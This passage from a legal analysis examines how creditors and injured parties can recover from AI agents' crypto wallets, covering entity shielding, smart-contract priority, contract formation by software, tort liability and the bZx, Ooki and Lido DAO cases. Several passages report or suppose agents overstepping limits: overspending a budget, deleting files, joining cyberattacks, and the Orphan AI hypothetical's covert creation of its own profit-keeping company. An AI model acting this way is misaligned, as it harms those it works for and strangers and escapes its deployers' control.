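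Limited liability on its own looks odd today, but it resembles a common arrangement in Rome. A slaveholder would give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, to trade with. If the slaveholder stayed out of the management, he was liable for the business's debts only up to the value of the fund plus whatever he had taken out of it. His personal creditors apparently had an equal claim on the fund with the business's creditors. Hansmann and colleagues admit that direct evidence of this equal claim is scarce, and they infer it partly from an explicit exception for funds given to sons with military honours. They know of no other significant form of business with the same pattern of liability and creditors' claims.

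Legislators would recreate the Roman case if they capped a deployer's liability at the wallet's balance and did nothing else. The agent's suppliers would lose their claim on the deployer's other property without gaining priority over the deployer's bank, which is the worst result in the table.

If the deployer has $2 million of other assets instead of $250,000, both groups of creditors are paid in full under one pool or under entity shielding alone. With both shields, the agent's creditors still receive 26.7 cents on the dollar, while the deployer keeps $1.5 million after paying the personal debts. A claimant should therefore check the deployer's finances before spending money on an argument about either shield, because entity shielding matters when the deployer cannot pay, and limited liability costs the agent's creditors most when the deployer could have paid.

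### What a locked key achieves

Now suppose that the agent's program created its private key inside sealed hardware and the deployer has never been able to use the key. If the deployer's bank wins a judgment over the personal loan, a court officer cannot sign a transfer from the wallet, and the deployer cannot obey an order to make one. In practice, the bank cannot reach the wallet, much as it could not reach a company's assets.

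Technical separation depends on who can move the tokens, while legal separation depends on whose debts the tokens must pay, and in what order. A wallet can have either without the other. For example, a company's tokens may sit in an account that its sole shareholder can empty from a phone, yet still belong to the company. Tokens controlled by a key that no human can use may still belong to the deployer.

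Hansmann and Kraakman identify three things that organisational law does when it creates a separate pool. It marks the firm's assets as those the firm owns in its own name, marks the firm's creditors as those with contracts in that name, and ranks the owners' personal creditors behind the firm's creditors. A blockchain address does the first fairly well, since anyone can see which tokens are there, though not who owns them. Signed orders could help with the second, at least for suppliers. A locked key does not do the third. If the hardware fails, or the agent sends money back to the deployer, the bank can claim the money on equal terms with the suppliers.

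The lock also keeps out the agent's own creditors. Assume that a contract holds the secured lender's collateral and pays the lender automatically, and that nobody can reach the other $200,000. If the deployer is liable for the agent's debts, the agent's unsecured creditors and the deployer's personal creditors share $250,000 against $1,250,000 of claims, and both groups receive 20 cents on the dollar. If the deployer isn't liable, the unsecured creditors receive nothing and the personal creditors receive 50 cents. Either way, the two groups together recover $200,000 less than under any rule in the table. A company's creditors give up access to the owner's house but can still reach the company's bank account. Suppliers to an agent with a locked wallet may be unable to reach either the wallet or the deployer's assets.

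The agent might choose to pay some creditors, and the ledger would process those payments one by one without first adding up the claims. Hansmann and colleagues argue that weak entity shielding generally needs a collective bankruptcy system, because a court can't tell what is left for the owner's personal creditors until it knows everything the firm owes. If creditors are paid in the order they arrive, a personal creditor who arrives early can take money that should have gone to the firm's suppliers. Strong shielding depends less on such a system, since personal creditors can't take the firm's assets on their own.

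A locked key resembles an arrangement that Hansmann and Kraakman call "agency with title", in which the owners of a business transfer its assets to a manager who promises to use them for the owners' benefit. This stops the owners' creditors from seizing the assets directly but exposes the assets to the manager's personal creditors. Trust law protects against the manager's creditors by separating what a trustee holds for others from what the trustee owns personally. Software can't fill the manager's role, even though it has no credit cards or mortgage of its own, because the manager must be a legal person who can take title. Hansmann and Kraakman add that, even with a human manager, the law might reasonably treat the assets as still belonging to the owners if the manager remains under the owners' control and must eventually give the assets back. A deployer who can still redirect the agent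 and collect its surplus is in a similar position to those owners.

### Can code rank creditors?

Blockchain lending is the clearest evidence that a program can set the order in which creditors are paid, at least for a single loan. The agent in the example could borrow its $200,000 by locking $300,000 of ether in a lending contract. If the price of ether falls past a set level, the contract lets an outsider repay some or all of the loan and take ether worth slightly more than the amount repaid. The lender is repaid before any other creditor without going to court, and the deployer's bank cannot get to the ether first.

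*Property Without Law* (Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that such mechanisms can make a restriction work much like a property right, even though no legislature created it. An ordinary contract binds only the people who make it, so if a buyer breaks a promise to pass on a restriction, the next buyer is free of it. A smart contract can attach the restriction to the token itself and apply it at every transfer.

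*On-Chain Asset Partitioning and the Future of Property without (Organizational) Law* (2025), a shorter piece by the same scholars, applies the idea to DAOs. A member's personal creditors can seize the member's tokens, but not the funds in the DAO's contract. The DAO's creditors can still pursue the members' other property, because no legal entity limits the members' liability. The members therefore get entity shielding without limited liability (the third row of the table), and they get it without registering anything.

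Their argument about locking money in is persuasive. A promise among co-owners not to withdraw money doesn't bind their creditors, but even a creditor can't withdraw money from a smart contract that has no withdrawal function. Hansmann and colleagues wrote in 2006 that protection against forced liquidation by creditors clearly depended on special rules of law. For assets that exist only on a blockchain, code can now provide much of that protection in practice.

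Priority is harder to establish, because the lending contract gives only one lender priority, for one debt, over assets already in the contract. The law of security interests has a similar limit. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that American law lets a debtor pledge a changing stock of assets but requires the paperwork to name each secured creditor, so a business would need a new filing for nearly every supplier. They concede that a law covering a changing group of creditors might be a workable substitute for entity law in establishing priority.

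A program might provide that flexibility. The agent could lock $200,000 in a reserve contract and register each supplier's invoice there. On default, the contract would divide the reserve in proportion to the unpaid invoices, and the deployer could not withdraw anything until all of them were paid. If $750,000 in registered invoices were unpaid, each supplier would automatically receive 26.7 cents per dollar owed and could still pursue the deployer for the rest. This would come much closer to entity shielding than a locked key does, because it gives the agent's creditors a fund they can collect from.

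The design works poorly for anyone who has no invoice. The stranger with the damaged files could be paid only if the contract accepted court judgments, which exist off the blockchain. The contract would then need an oracle, an outside service that reports such facts to smart contracts, and the oracle's operator could decide who was paid. The design is also vulnerable to false invoices. If the deployer had the agent register a friend's sham claim for $250,000, the honest suppliers' share would fall from 26.7 cents on the dollar to 20. The contract would check only that the signature was valid, whereas an insolvency officer could ask what the friend had supplied.

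A court can also decide who keeps the tokens after the program has paid them out. If the deployer filled the reserve to cheat the bank, a judge may order the suppliers who were paid to return the money, even though nobody can reverse the transfer on the ledger. Bechtold and colleagues describe property law as the "tie breaker" between incompatible contracts. Here the bank's claim arises outside the blockchain, so the program cannot prevent or settle the conflict.

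Buyers evaded a less ambitious scheme, which is another reason for caution. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital art, used smart contracts to pay artists a royalty on each resale. Buyers found that they could put the original token inside a new one and sell the new one elsewhere. Because the original never changed hands, the royalty clause never ran. OpenSea stopped collecting the royalties in February 2024, though a newer standard can block sales on marketplaces that avoid them. A deployer could try to get around a wallet's transfer restrictions in a similar way, by selling control of the wallet and so passing on its value without moving a token.

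Code does not always lock a DAO's funds in. The best-known DAO, called simply The DAO, launched in 2016 and raised over $150 million in ether to invest by vote. According to Rodrigues (2019), in *Law and the Blockchain*, its designer worried that a majority might vote to send itself all the money, so the code allowed any token holder to split off into a new DAO with a proportionate share of the ether. A personal creditor who had obtained a member's tokens could presumably have left the same way. The DAO therefore lacked the protection against withdrawal on which the argument for code-based shielding depends. Its designer had a good reason for leaving it out, since Hansmann and colleagues count exploitation by those in control among the drawbacks of strong entity shielding.

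The exit also had a flaw that let someone request the same ether repeatedly before the program updated their balance. In June 2016, someone used it to move about $50 million of ether into a split-off DAO. An open letter, supposedly from that person, claimed the ether as a legitimate reward under terms that made the code the final authority. Ethereum's users disagreed over whether to reverse the transfer, and the ledger split into two versions, Ethereum and Ethereum Classic. Who held the ether depended on which version people used. Few agents will ever hold enough for anyone to consider rewriting a ledger because of them, but the episode shows that even a ledger's history depends on people continuing to accept it.

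Promoters who sell tokens in physical property use companies to hold the investment. *Property Without Law* describes investors who bought tokens in the St. Regis hotel in Aspen, Colorado, for $18 million. The tokens represented a 19 per cent interest held through a Maryland corporation formed for the purpose. RealT, a firm that sells tokens in rental houses, holds each house in its own series of a Delaware limited liability company. In both cases the tokens make the investment easier to transfer, while the company keeps the building separate from the investors' personal debts.

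Legal partitions have exceptions too. *The Essential Roles of Agency Law* (Rauterberg, 2020) shows that agency law adds a partition between a firm's assets and its managers' assets. It also points to reverse veil piercing, in which a court disregards entity shielding. A company around the wallet therefore gives strong but not guaranteed protection against the deployer's creditors.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of entity that would be owned by humans, run by AIs and able to hold property in its own name. An AI could dispose of the A-corp's assets only by presenting a secure digital certificate, and without it the law would treat the A-corp as having done nothing. The certificate resembles a private key, but the law would recognise it as authority to act for the A-corp, the legal owner of the assets.

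### Evidence of a separate pool

A claimant needs different evidence to prove that the wallet is a separate pool of assets than to prove who controls it. A certificate of incorporation or a trust deed shows that an entity exists, but the claimant also needs records that connect the entity to the wallet's address, such as company accounts that list the wallet, a custody agreement in the company's name, or a document transferring the tokens to the trustee. The date of the transfer also matters, because the deployer's personal creditors may challenge a transfer made after the deployer stopped paying them.

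The agent's orders and invoices also matter, because a supplier is the company's creditor if its contract names the company, but may have to claim alongside the deployer's personal lenders if the contract names only the deployer. Payments for the deployer's rent or holidays suggest that the wallet is not a separate pool, particularly if the company's books don't record them as loans, wages or dividends. If there is no entity, or nothing connects it to the wallet, the agent's suppliers should expect the deployer's bank to claim the same tokens on equal terms.

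## Finding someone who answers for the agent's debts

If no company or trust holds the wallet, a claimant needs a person to sue. The tokens' owner is the obvious candidate, but the agent's contracts may bind someone else. A developer who never owned any of the tokens may also have to compensate a stranger whose files the agent damaged.

### Who owns the money

Software cannot own property, so the tokens belong to some person or to nobody. The deployer who put in the first funds usually has the best claim, because giving a program the key does not transfer ownership of the tokens.

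Users of a platform may have a claim too. If they deposit USDC for an agent to spend on their behalf, the terms of service largely determine whether they still own the tokens or only have a claim against the platform. A user who says the platform held the tokens on trust needs evidence of that. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal left open whether bitcoin can be held on trust, but found no trust over the bitcoin in a customer's exchange account.

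It is harder to tell who owns a gift sent to an agent. Truth Terminal could not legally accept the bitcoin that Marc Andreessen sent it. A court might decide that Andreessen meant the money for Ayrey, that he meant Ayrey to hold it for some purpose, or that the gift failed and Andreessen still owned the bitcoin. The posts that led to the transfer would be important evidence.

A developer who only supplied the software usually has the weakest claim, because people who use a tool ordinarily keep what they earn with it. A licence that reserves a share of the earnings would change that.

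### The Orphan AI hypothetical

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) describes a case in which an agent starts earning money on its own account. A company called Parent builds a program, Orphan AI, to search patent records for gaps between existing inventions that a new one could fill. Parent's employees handle the patents it suggests, and the program markets licences. Parent has also told it to generate profit. Unknown to Parent, Orphan AI finds inventions that nobody has applied to patent. It creates a second program and a company, Orphan, Inc., which uses these discoveries to sell medical diagnostic software and keeps the profits.

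The case is simple until the second company appears, because Parent owns Orphan AI, takes its profits and is responsible for its liabilities. Fagan argues that at this stage it doesn't matter whether the program is legally a tool or an agent.

Under present law, an American corporation needs human directors. A limited liability company might exist without members, but it is uncertain whether it could do so beyond a grace period, commonly 90 days. Fagan therefore assumes that legislators have changed the law. Even then, Parent could recover the value of Orphan, Inc.'s use of Parent's intellectual property. If the diagnostic software harmed someone, Parent might argue that it neither controlled nor foresaw the new business. Fagan replies that courts could apply strict liability, which does not depend on fault.

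Fagan applies accession to decide who owns Orphan, Inc. Under this rule, the owner of one thing also owns another thing closely connected to it. The owner of a cow owns its calf, for example, and the owner of a deposit owns the interest on it. Fagan admits that a program running far from its creator does not fit the settled examples neatly. The closest comparison is with mixed goods, which go to whoever supplied the more valuable input. Orphan AI did most of the work, but none of it could have happened if Parent had not created Orphan AI.

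That comparison does not settle the matter, because the philosopher David Hume also gave a "separate and independent" existence as one reason for treating one part of a compound as the more important. Fagan decides the matter on incentives, arguing that Parent would invest less in developing Orphan AI if it could not keep the proceeds, so the law should give Parent everything.

The result is sensible, but it is easier to reach in the hypothetical because Parent is both developer and deployer. Suppose a hobbyist puts $200 into an agent built on a large company's model, and the agent earns $50,000. A test based on the more valuable input might favour the company, because it spent far more on the model, and that is surely wrong. The rule about interest works better for a wallet because it ties the earnings to the money that produced them, and so to the hobbyist, unless a contract provides otherwise.

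The economist Tyler Cowen, whose argument Fagan discusses, suggests that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without human instructions. Cowen also sees the danger that people would set agents to work, renounce ownership and enjoy the services tax-free. Creditors have the same reason as the tax authorities to resist the conclusion that such agents have no owner.

### Lost and abandoned wallets

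An agent can become impossible to trace to its deployer by accident or because the deployer wanted to hide. American law on found property offers some guidance. Someone who picks up a loose $20 bill from a restaurant floor can generally keep it. If the bill is inside a wallet, the law usually treats it as mislaid, and the restaurant holds it for the owner. The true owner's rights ordinarily override the finder's. Property counts as abandoned only if there is evidence that the owner meant to give it up. Statutes modify these rules, sometimes in favour of a public authority.

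Few deployers will meet the test for abandonment. A deployer who loses the key or hides from a creditor has not chosen to give up the tokens. The tokens still belong to the deployer, so the deployer's creditors can still make claims against them. Even publicly renouncing the agent should not release a deployer from existing debts.

For agents with no traceable owner, Fagan proposes two rules. If the program sits on servers that only one firm uses, that firm owns it by accession. If it runs on a shared cloud, the first person to gain decrypted access owns it, because a cloud provider such as Amazon has no more reason than anyone else to improve a program on its machines. Fagan would have governments or charities pay bounties when capture costs more than the program is worth. Fagan argues that automatic state ownership would achieve little because the state would still have to catch the agent.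 Computer misuse law currently forbids breaking in, so legislators would have to create an exception.

First possession is a better rule for stray programs than for wallets with debts. The agent in the earlier example has $400,000 in its wallet and owes $950,000. If someone captures it and takes the tokens free of the debts, the creditors can no longer collect from the wallet. If the captor also takes on the debts, they lose $550,000, so nobody will attempt the capture. Paying the captor a reward from the wallet, like the award a ship's rescuer can claim, would avoid both problems and leave the rest for the creditors.

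### Contracts that no human read

A supplier that sells to an agent has to show that there was a contract and that it binds somebody. Showing that there was a contract is easy in the United States. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed its terms. An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without an individual's review. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted UETA.

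The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule but, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, requires the program's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". UETA also assumes a person on each side, and its definition of a person covers individuals, companies, trusts and estates, but not software. Both statutes therefore help a supplier who has already connected the agent to a deployer, but if there is nobody to connect it to, neither makes anyone else answerable for its debts.

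The common law reaches the same conclusion through different reasoning. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. DeMott led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. She explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a program cannot be an agent or a principal, because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. On this view, an "electronic agent" is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

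*Quoine* shows how a court can apply contract law when software makes the contracts. B2C2, a trading firm, used software to sell ether for bitcoin on an exchange run by Quoine. A director of B2C2 had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the exchange had no orders on its book. In April 2017, after Quoine changed some passwords, its pricing program could no longer collect market prices from elsewhere. The exchange's system then flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

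Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. The two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, but not about the terms of the trades, and a mistake about the surrounding circumstances was not enough to undo the trades. The judges refused to imagine what human traders would have agreed to on a trading floor, because the parties had chosen to deal through software.

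The Singapore Court of Appeal also had to decide whose knowledge counts when one side claims that the other exploited a mistake. It ruled that what matters is what the programmer, or the person running the software, knew from the time of programming until the contract was made. B2C2 would have had a weaker case if its director had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and had set the price to take advantage of that.

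This test suits software that always produces the same output from the same input, as B2C2's did. A language model can respond to the same request in different ways, and no programmer chose the price it offers. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this gap in Singapore's law of mistake. For such a model, the later part of the *Quoine* period may be more useful than the earlier part. If the logs show that a deployer noticed the agent profiting from sellers' pricing errors and left it running, a court can use the deployer's knowledge at that point as evidence, whatever the model's developers had in mind.

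### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose a deployer tells an agent to spend no more than $500 on computing, and it orders $8,000 worth on credit. If the program is an instrument, the order is the deployer's, much as if the deployer had typed the wrong number. DeMott contrasts this with an employee who goes off on a "frolic", for which the employer is not liable. The user of a malfunctioning program has no such excuse, even if the user could not have anticipated the malfunction.

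The deployer could still rely on the law of mistake, particularly if the seller knew that something had gone wrong. UETA also lets an individual out of a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's program. The program must have given them no chance to correct the error, and they must report it promptly and keep no benefit. This rule does not help a deployer whose own program made the error.

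A court might instead borrow the rules for human agents, which would weaken the supplier's position. The agent had no actual authority to spend $8,000, so the supplier would have to show apparent authority. Under the definition in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, the supplier must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", so the agent's own assurances do not count.

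Two cases that DeMott discusses illustrate when a company must honour a deal made in its name. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a recording company told its representative to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to the takings. The representative promised ordinary, unconditional fees, and the company had to honour them because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with an email address at a company's domain bought scrap railcars and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The company did not have to pay, because an email address shows some connection with a business but not permission to buy railcars for it.

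A secret $500 limit looks like the one in *Kidd* if the deployer has presented the agent to suppliers as its buyer. If the agent is identified only by a wallet address, the case is closer to that of the man with the email account, since the deployer has told the supplier nothing. The difference matters more than it would for a human agent, because a supplier can usually sue a person who falsely claimed authority but cannot sue a program. Since the deployer, unlike the supplier, can also set a hard limit in the wallet, it is better to treat the program as an instrument, at least where the deployer chose the agent and gave it the means to place orders.

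Rauterberg's theory of agency law helps explain why that law fits software badly. When a human manager signs a contract for a firm, agency law treats the signature as the firm's and keeps the firm's assets separate from the manager's. "Agent shielding" prevents the firm's creditors from taking the manager's house, and "principal shielding" prevents the manager's personal creditors from taking the firm's cash. Courts sometimes set either shield aside. Contracts alone could not produce this arrangement, just as they could not produce entity shielding.

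Only the attribution matters for a software agent, because software has no house or personal creditors. Either the deployer owes the $8,000 or nobody does. The shields still protect the humans who look after the agent. An engineer who places orders openly in an employer's name does not normally owe the price. If the engineer hides the employer's existence, the supplier can usually hold the engineer personally liable on the contract. The only visible maintainer of an anonymous project could face the same liability.

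### Harm to strangers

The stranger with the damaged files has no contract and will usually have to prove negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* describes the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property. A deployer might fail to take ordinary care by giving an agent access it did not need, ignoring warnings in the logs or providing no way to stop the agent.

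*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that deployers should usually lose if their defence is that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The legal test is whether a person could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. There are now published cases of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, so unpredictable behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk. The argument is strong when an agent with permission to delete files deletes the wrong ones, but weaker when a harmless task leads to a kind of damage that nobody had reported before.

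Courts tend to reject the idea that software is responsible for itself. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a US court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, which is already a legal person, so the case does not give software legal personhood.

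A developer may be liable for its own negligence or for a defective product. Baker McKenzie expects the rules on defects, component parts and failures to warn to be important in California. A developer's best defence may be that the deployer changed the agent or ignored the developer's instructions. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after the company's agents allegedly took part in several cyberattacks. The suit is an early test of how much protection a developer must build into its agents.

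In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they decide whether it is defective. The Directive covers the destruction of data unless the data is used professionally, so it might help a student who lost photographs but not a firm that lost its accounts. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the developers of some anonymous agents could escape liability under it.

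Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a tort that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a bookkeeper carelessly deletes a client's files, the client doesn't have to prove that the employer was careless too. A program is not an employee, so if an agent deletes the files, the client may have to prove that the deployer was careless. The instrument theory helps suppliers, who can treat the agent's orders as the deployer's, but it can leave injured strangers worse off than if a human had done the same work. Courts could extend vicarious liability to agents by analogy with employment, or legislators could impose strict liability. Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for deployers as an open question, and warn that it could deter people from using agents unless there are practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

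### California's statute on autonomy

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Assembly approved the final version of the bill by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and it became law in October 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet had opposed it. In a letter to the governor, the bill's sponsor argued that the defence would leave injured people with no recourse, and that even the opponents agreed with the principle (University of San Diego, 2025).

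The statute does not make anyone liable, so the claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. A defendant can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For example, a deployer who is barred from arguing that the agent acted alone may still argue that no reasonable person would have expected an agent with read-only access to find a way to delete files, though much the same facts could support both arguments. The statute's main practical effect may be to keep the dispute on what the deployer and developer did, and to stop them from blaming an agent that nobody can sue.

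### Provider terms and spending mandates

Companies that supply wallets and models also use contracts to decide who bears a loss. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, with a human approving each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, reports that OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchant and preserve the usual rights to dispute a card payment. Those rights work well when goods never arrive, but are less clear when the agent ordered the wrong thing and the merchant delivered it.

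A provider's terms do not always give it the protection it expects. Quoine warned on its website that it might cancel a trade at an "aberrant" price, but its user agreement described completed orders as irreversible, and the court found no term that allowed the cancellation. Terms also bind only the people who agreed to them, so they can shift a loss from the provider to the deployer but do not affect a stranger's claim in tort.

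The payments industry proposes to solve this problem with spending mandates, which are signed records of what the user asked for and approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses them. Wagman, who founded the AI firm Integria, thinks mandates are necessary but not enough, and gives the example of an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget, but a signature cannot show whether the agent understood the request.

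Wagman wants mandates to record the user's priorities as well as price limits, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." Wagman also wants the industry to agree in advance on who bears a loss, perhaps by choosing whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card networks did something similar when they shifted certain fraud losses to whichever party had not adopted chip technology. Wagman doubts that companies will settle this through private standards alone, because each company writing them would prefer that another bear the loss.

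Mandates would change the dispute over the $8,000 order if the seller's system could read the $500 limit, because the seller could then hardly claim to have believed that the agent had authority to exceed it. If the deployer kept the limit private, the seller would be in much the same position as the singers in *Kidd*. A deployer who wants protection from overspending therefore has reason to make the limit visible to sellers. Mandates help less when a claimant cannot find the deployer, since, as Blycha and colleagues point out, a protocol can confirm technical permission without establishing who is legally responsible.

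### If the deployer is dead, bankrupt or unknown

An agent can go on trading after its deployer dies. Its tokens then belong to the estate, which also owes the debts the agent ran up before the death. It is less clear whether the estate owes later debts. A human agent's authority generally ends once the agent learns of the principal's death, but a program may never receive that information. Because UETA counts an estate as a person, an executor who knows about the agent and leaves it running probably makes the estate a party to its new contracts. If nobody knows the agent exists, a supplier's best argument may be that the estate should pay for any benefit it kept.

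Bankruptcy gives an insolvency officer control of the deployer's property, at least in an ordinary liquidation, but the agent may keep running. In the United States, the officer may be able to recover each payment the agent signs after the bankruptcy begins, so a supplier who received USDC in good faith could have to give it back. Debts that an individual deployer incurs after that date generally survive the bankruptcy, so the supplier can still sue for them, although the deployer may have little left to pay with.

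A deployer who can't be identified still owns the tokens and owes the debts, but the claimant has nobody to serve with court papers. The company that hosts the agent is easier to find. Fagan notes that hosts are generally liable only if they knowingly facilitate illegal activity, and thinks the case for making a cloud host responsible is weak unless the host can easily isolate or remove the program. A claimant should therefore send the host detailed evidence early, so that if it keeps the agent running, it will find it harder to claim it didn't know. The payment records may also lead to several people who funded and maintained the agent and shared its takings. If they were carrying on a business together, the claimant may be able to sue any one of them as a partner for the whole debt.

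## Suing when there is no company: the DAO cases

Claimants have already tried to hold people liable as partners in DAOs, which have a treasury and software but often no company. Four such lawsuits in California's federal courts are the closest precedent for an agent's wallet that has no legal wrapper. The main difficulty in applying the rulings to an AI agent is that people voted on what the software did in all four cases, whereas an agent may have no voters.

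### What makes people partners

A general partnership can form without paperwork. Under California's Corporations Code, two or more persons form one when they associate to carry on a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership".

Companies count as persons, so two investment firms can be partners. Carrying on a business together mostly means having a right to help manage it, though no partner has to control it alone. A share of the profits is good evidence of co-ownership, but California does not require it. In *Holmes v. Lerner* (1999), which the DAO rulings rely on, the court found a partnership between two women who had started the cosmetics brand Urban Decay without agreeing how to split the profits. A group that has formed a company or another entity under a different statute isn't a partnership.

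Suppose three friends each put $2,000 into an agent, decide in a group chat what it should sell, and plan to split what it earns. The agent wrecks a stranger's server, and the stranger wins a $90,000 judgment against the partnership and all three friends. The agent's wallet holds only $6,000, so the stranger can collect the other $84,000 from whichever friend has savings. That friend can then try to recover $28,000 from each of the other two.

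Some rules limit the partners' personal liability. A judgment against the partnership alone can't be collected from a partner's own property, so the stranger has to sue the friends by name. California also generally requires creditors to try to collect from the partnership's assets first. A court can lift that requirement if those assets are clearly too small or too hard to reach, and a locked wallet would be a good reason to do so. A partner who joins later is not personally liable for what the partnership already owed.

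### The bZx theft

The bZx Protocol let people lend cryptocurrency and trade it with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, first controlled it through a limited liability company, bZeroX LLC. In August 2021 the company transferred its assets to the bZx DAO and dissolved. From then on, anyone who held BZRX tokens could propose and vote on changes and treasury spending. Kistner said on a public call that the founders could do nothing if regulators asked them to comply, because "we've given it all to the community".

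That November a hacker emailed one of the developers a Word document containing malicious software. When the developer opened it, the hacker got a private key that could move all users' funds on two of the three blockchains the protocol used. The hacker stole about $55 million. The DAO voted for a compensation plan that included "debt tokens", which it would gradually buy back. The victims calculated that full repayment would take thousands of years.

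In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), nineteen victims who had lost $1.7 million between them sued for negligence, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let most of the case go ahead. Judge Larry Burns found it plausible that the token holders were partners, since they could vote to hire people and to pay the treasury out to themselves, as a company pays dividends. The defendants objected that the tokens gave them a say over only a few matters, but the judge replied that a partner's powers can be limited. The defendants also argued that unlimited liability for every token holder would be a radical change in the law. He was unsympathetic, because the founders had given up a limited liability company and registered nothing in its place.

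On this reasoning, everyone who held a BZRX token was a partner, including people who never voted. The claim continued against Kistner and two investment firms, Hashed and AGE. It failed against Leveragebox, the company operating the trading product at the time of the theft, because the victims had not alleged that it held tokens, helped to manage the DAO or shared its profits. The judge also dismissed Bean from the case on a separate ground, and left the victims free to try again.

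The defendants made two other arguments that an agent's deployer might copy. First, they said the protocol was "non-custodial" because users kept their own passwords. The judge thought the label meaningless when one developer's key could move everybody's money. Second, they said users had accepted terms of use that barred the claim. The judge held that the terms did not bind users, because the link to them was in small type at the foot of the home page, below at least eighteen other links. A disclaimer in an agent's public profile would probably not protect its deployer either.

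### Serving court papers through a chat box

The bZx DAO renamed itself Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar contracts, sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading platform and failing to check customers' identities. Bean, Kistner and their former company had settled with the CFTC. The DAO had no address and no officers, so the CFTC had nobody to hand the court papers to.

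The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sent its summons and complaint to Ooki DAO through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this in an *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service*. Four outside groups then objected, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, argued that a chat box and a forum were not likely to give actual notice to the token holders who had voted.

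The judge in the case, William Orrick, rejected the objections that December in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). California's usual rules for serving an association call for an officer, a registered agent or, failing those, a member and a mailing address. Since the DAO had no address, he turned to a catch-all rule that allows any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". Soon after the CFTC posted the papers, someone on the forum acknowledged the lawsuit and discussed what to do next, which was evidence that the notice had arrived. When the CFTC mentioned at a hearing that Bean and Kistner held tokens, the judge had the agency serve them as well.

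The objectors also said that the DAO was a technology and that suing it was like suing the internet. Orrick answered that the token holders controlled keys that could change the code, suspend trading and direct users' funds. He classed them as an unincorporated association, a looser category than a partnership, with no need to seek profit. The category requires a group with a common purpose and a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires the law to recognise the group. Holders who never voted still belonged to it. He wrote that the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and that "someone must be responsible". His ruling allowed the CFTC to sue the group, but did not decide that the group had broken the law or that its members owed its debts.

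Ooki DAO never appeared in court, so on 8 June 2023 Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment against it (*Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, barred the DAO from further violations and ordered the removal of its website. According to a CFTC statement (2023), the order covers companies that supply the DAO's web hosting or domain name, which gave the regulator identifiable businesses to contact.

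The *Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is against only Ooki DAO, so it does not by itself let the CFTC take money from a token holder's bank account.

### Which investors can be partners

In the next major ruling, which concerned Lido, the court took a narrower view of who is a partner. Lido pools its users' ether and stakes it, putting it up as collateral to earn rewards for checking Ethereum transactions. It keeps 5 per cent of the rewards, or about $50 million a year on the plaintiff's figures. Holders of its LDO tokens vote on how to run it. One founder lived in Cyprus and another in the Cocos Islands, and the third's whereabouts seemed to be unknown.

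Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO tokens on an exchange in spring 2023, sold them at a loss in June, and sued Lido in December. He claimed the tokens were securities that Lido should have registered. Since the founders were out of reach, he also sued four investment firms as Lido's partners.

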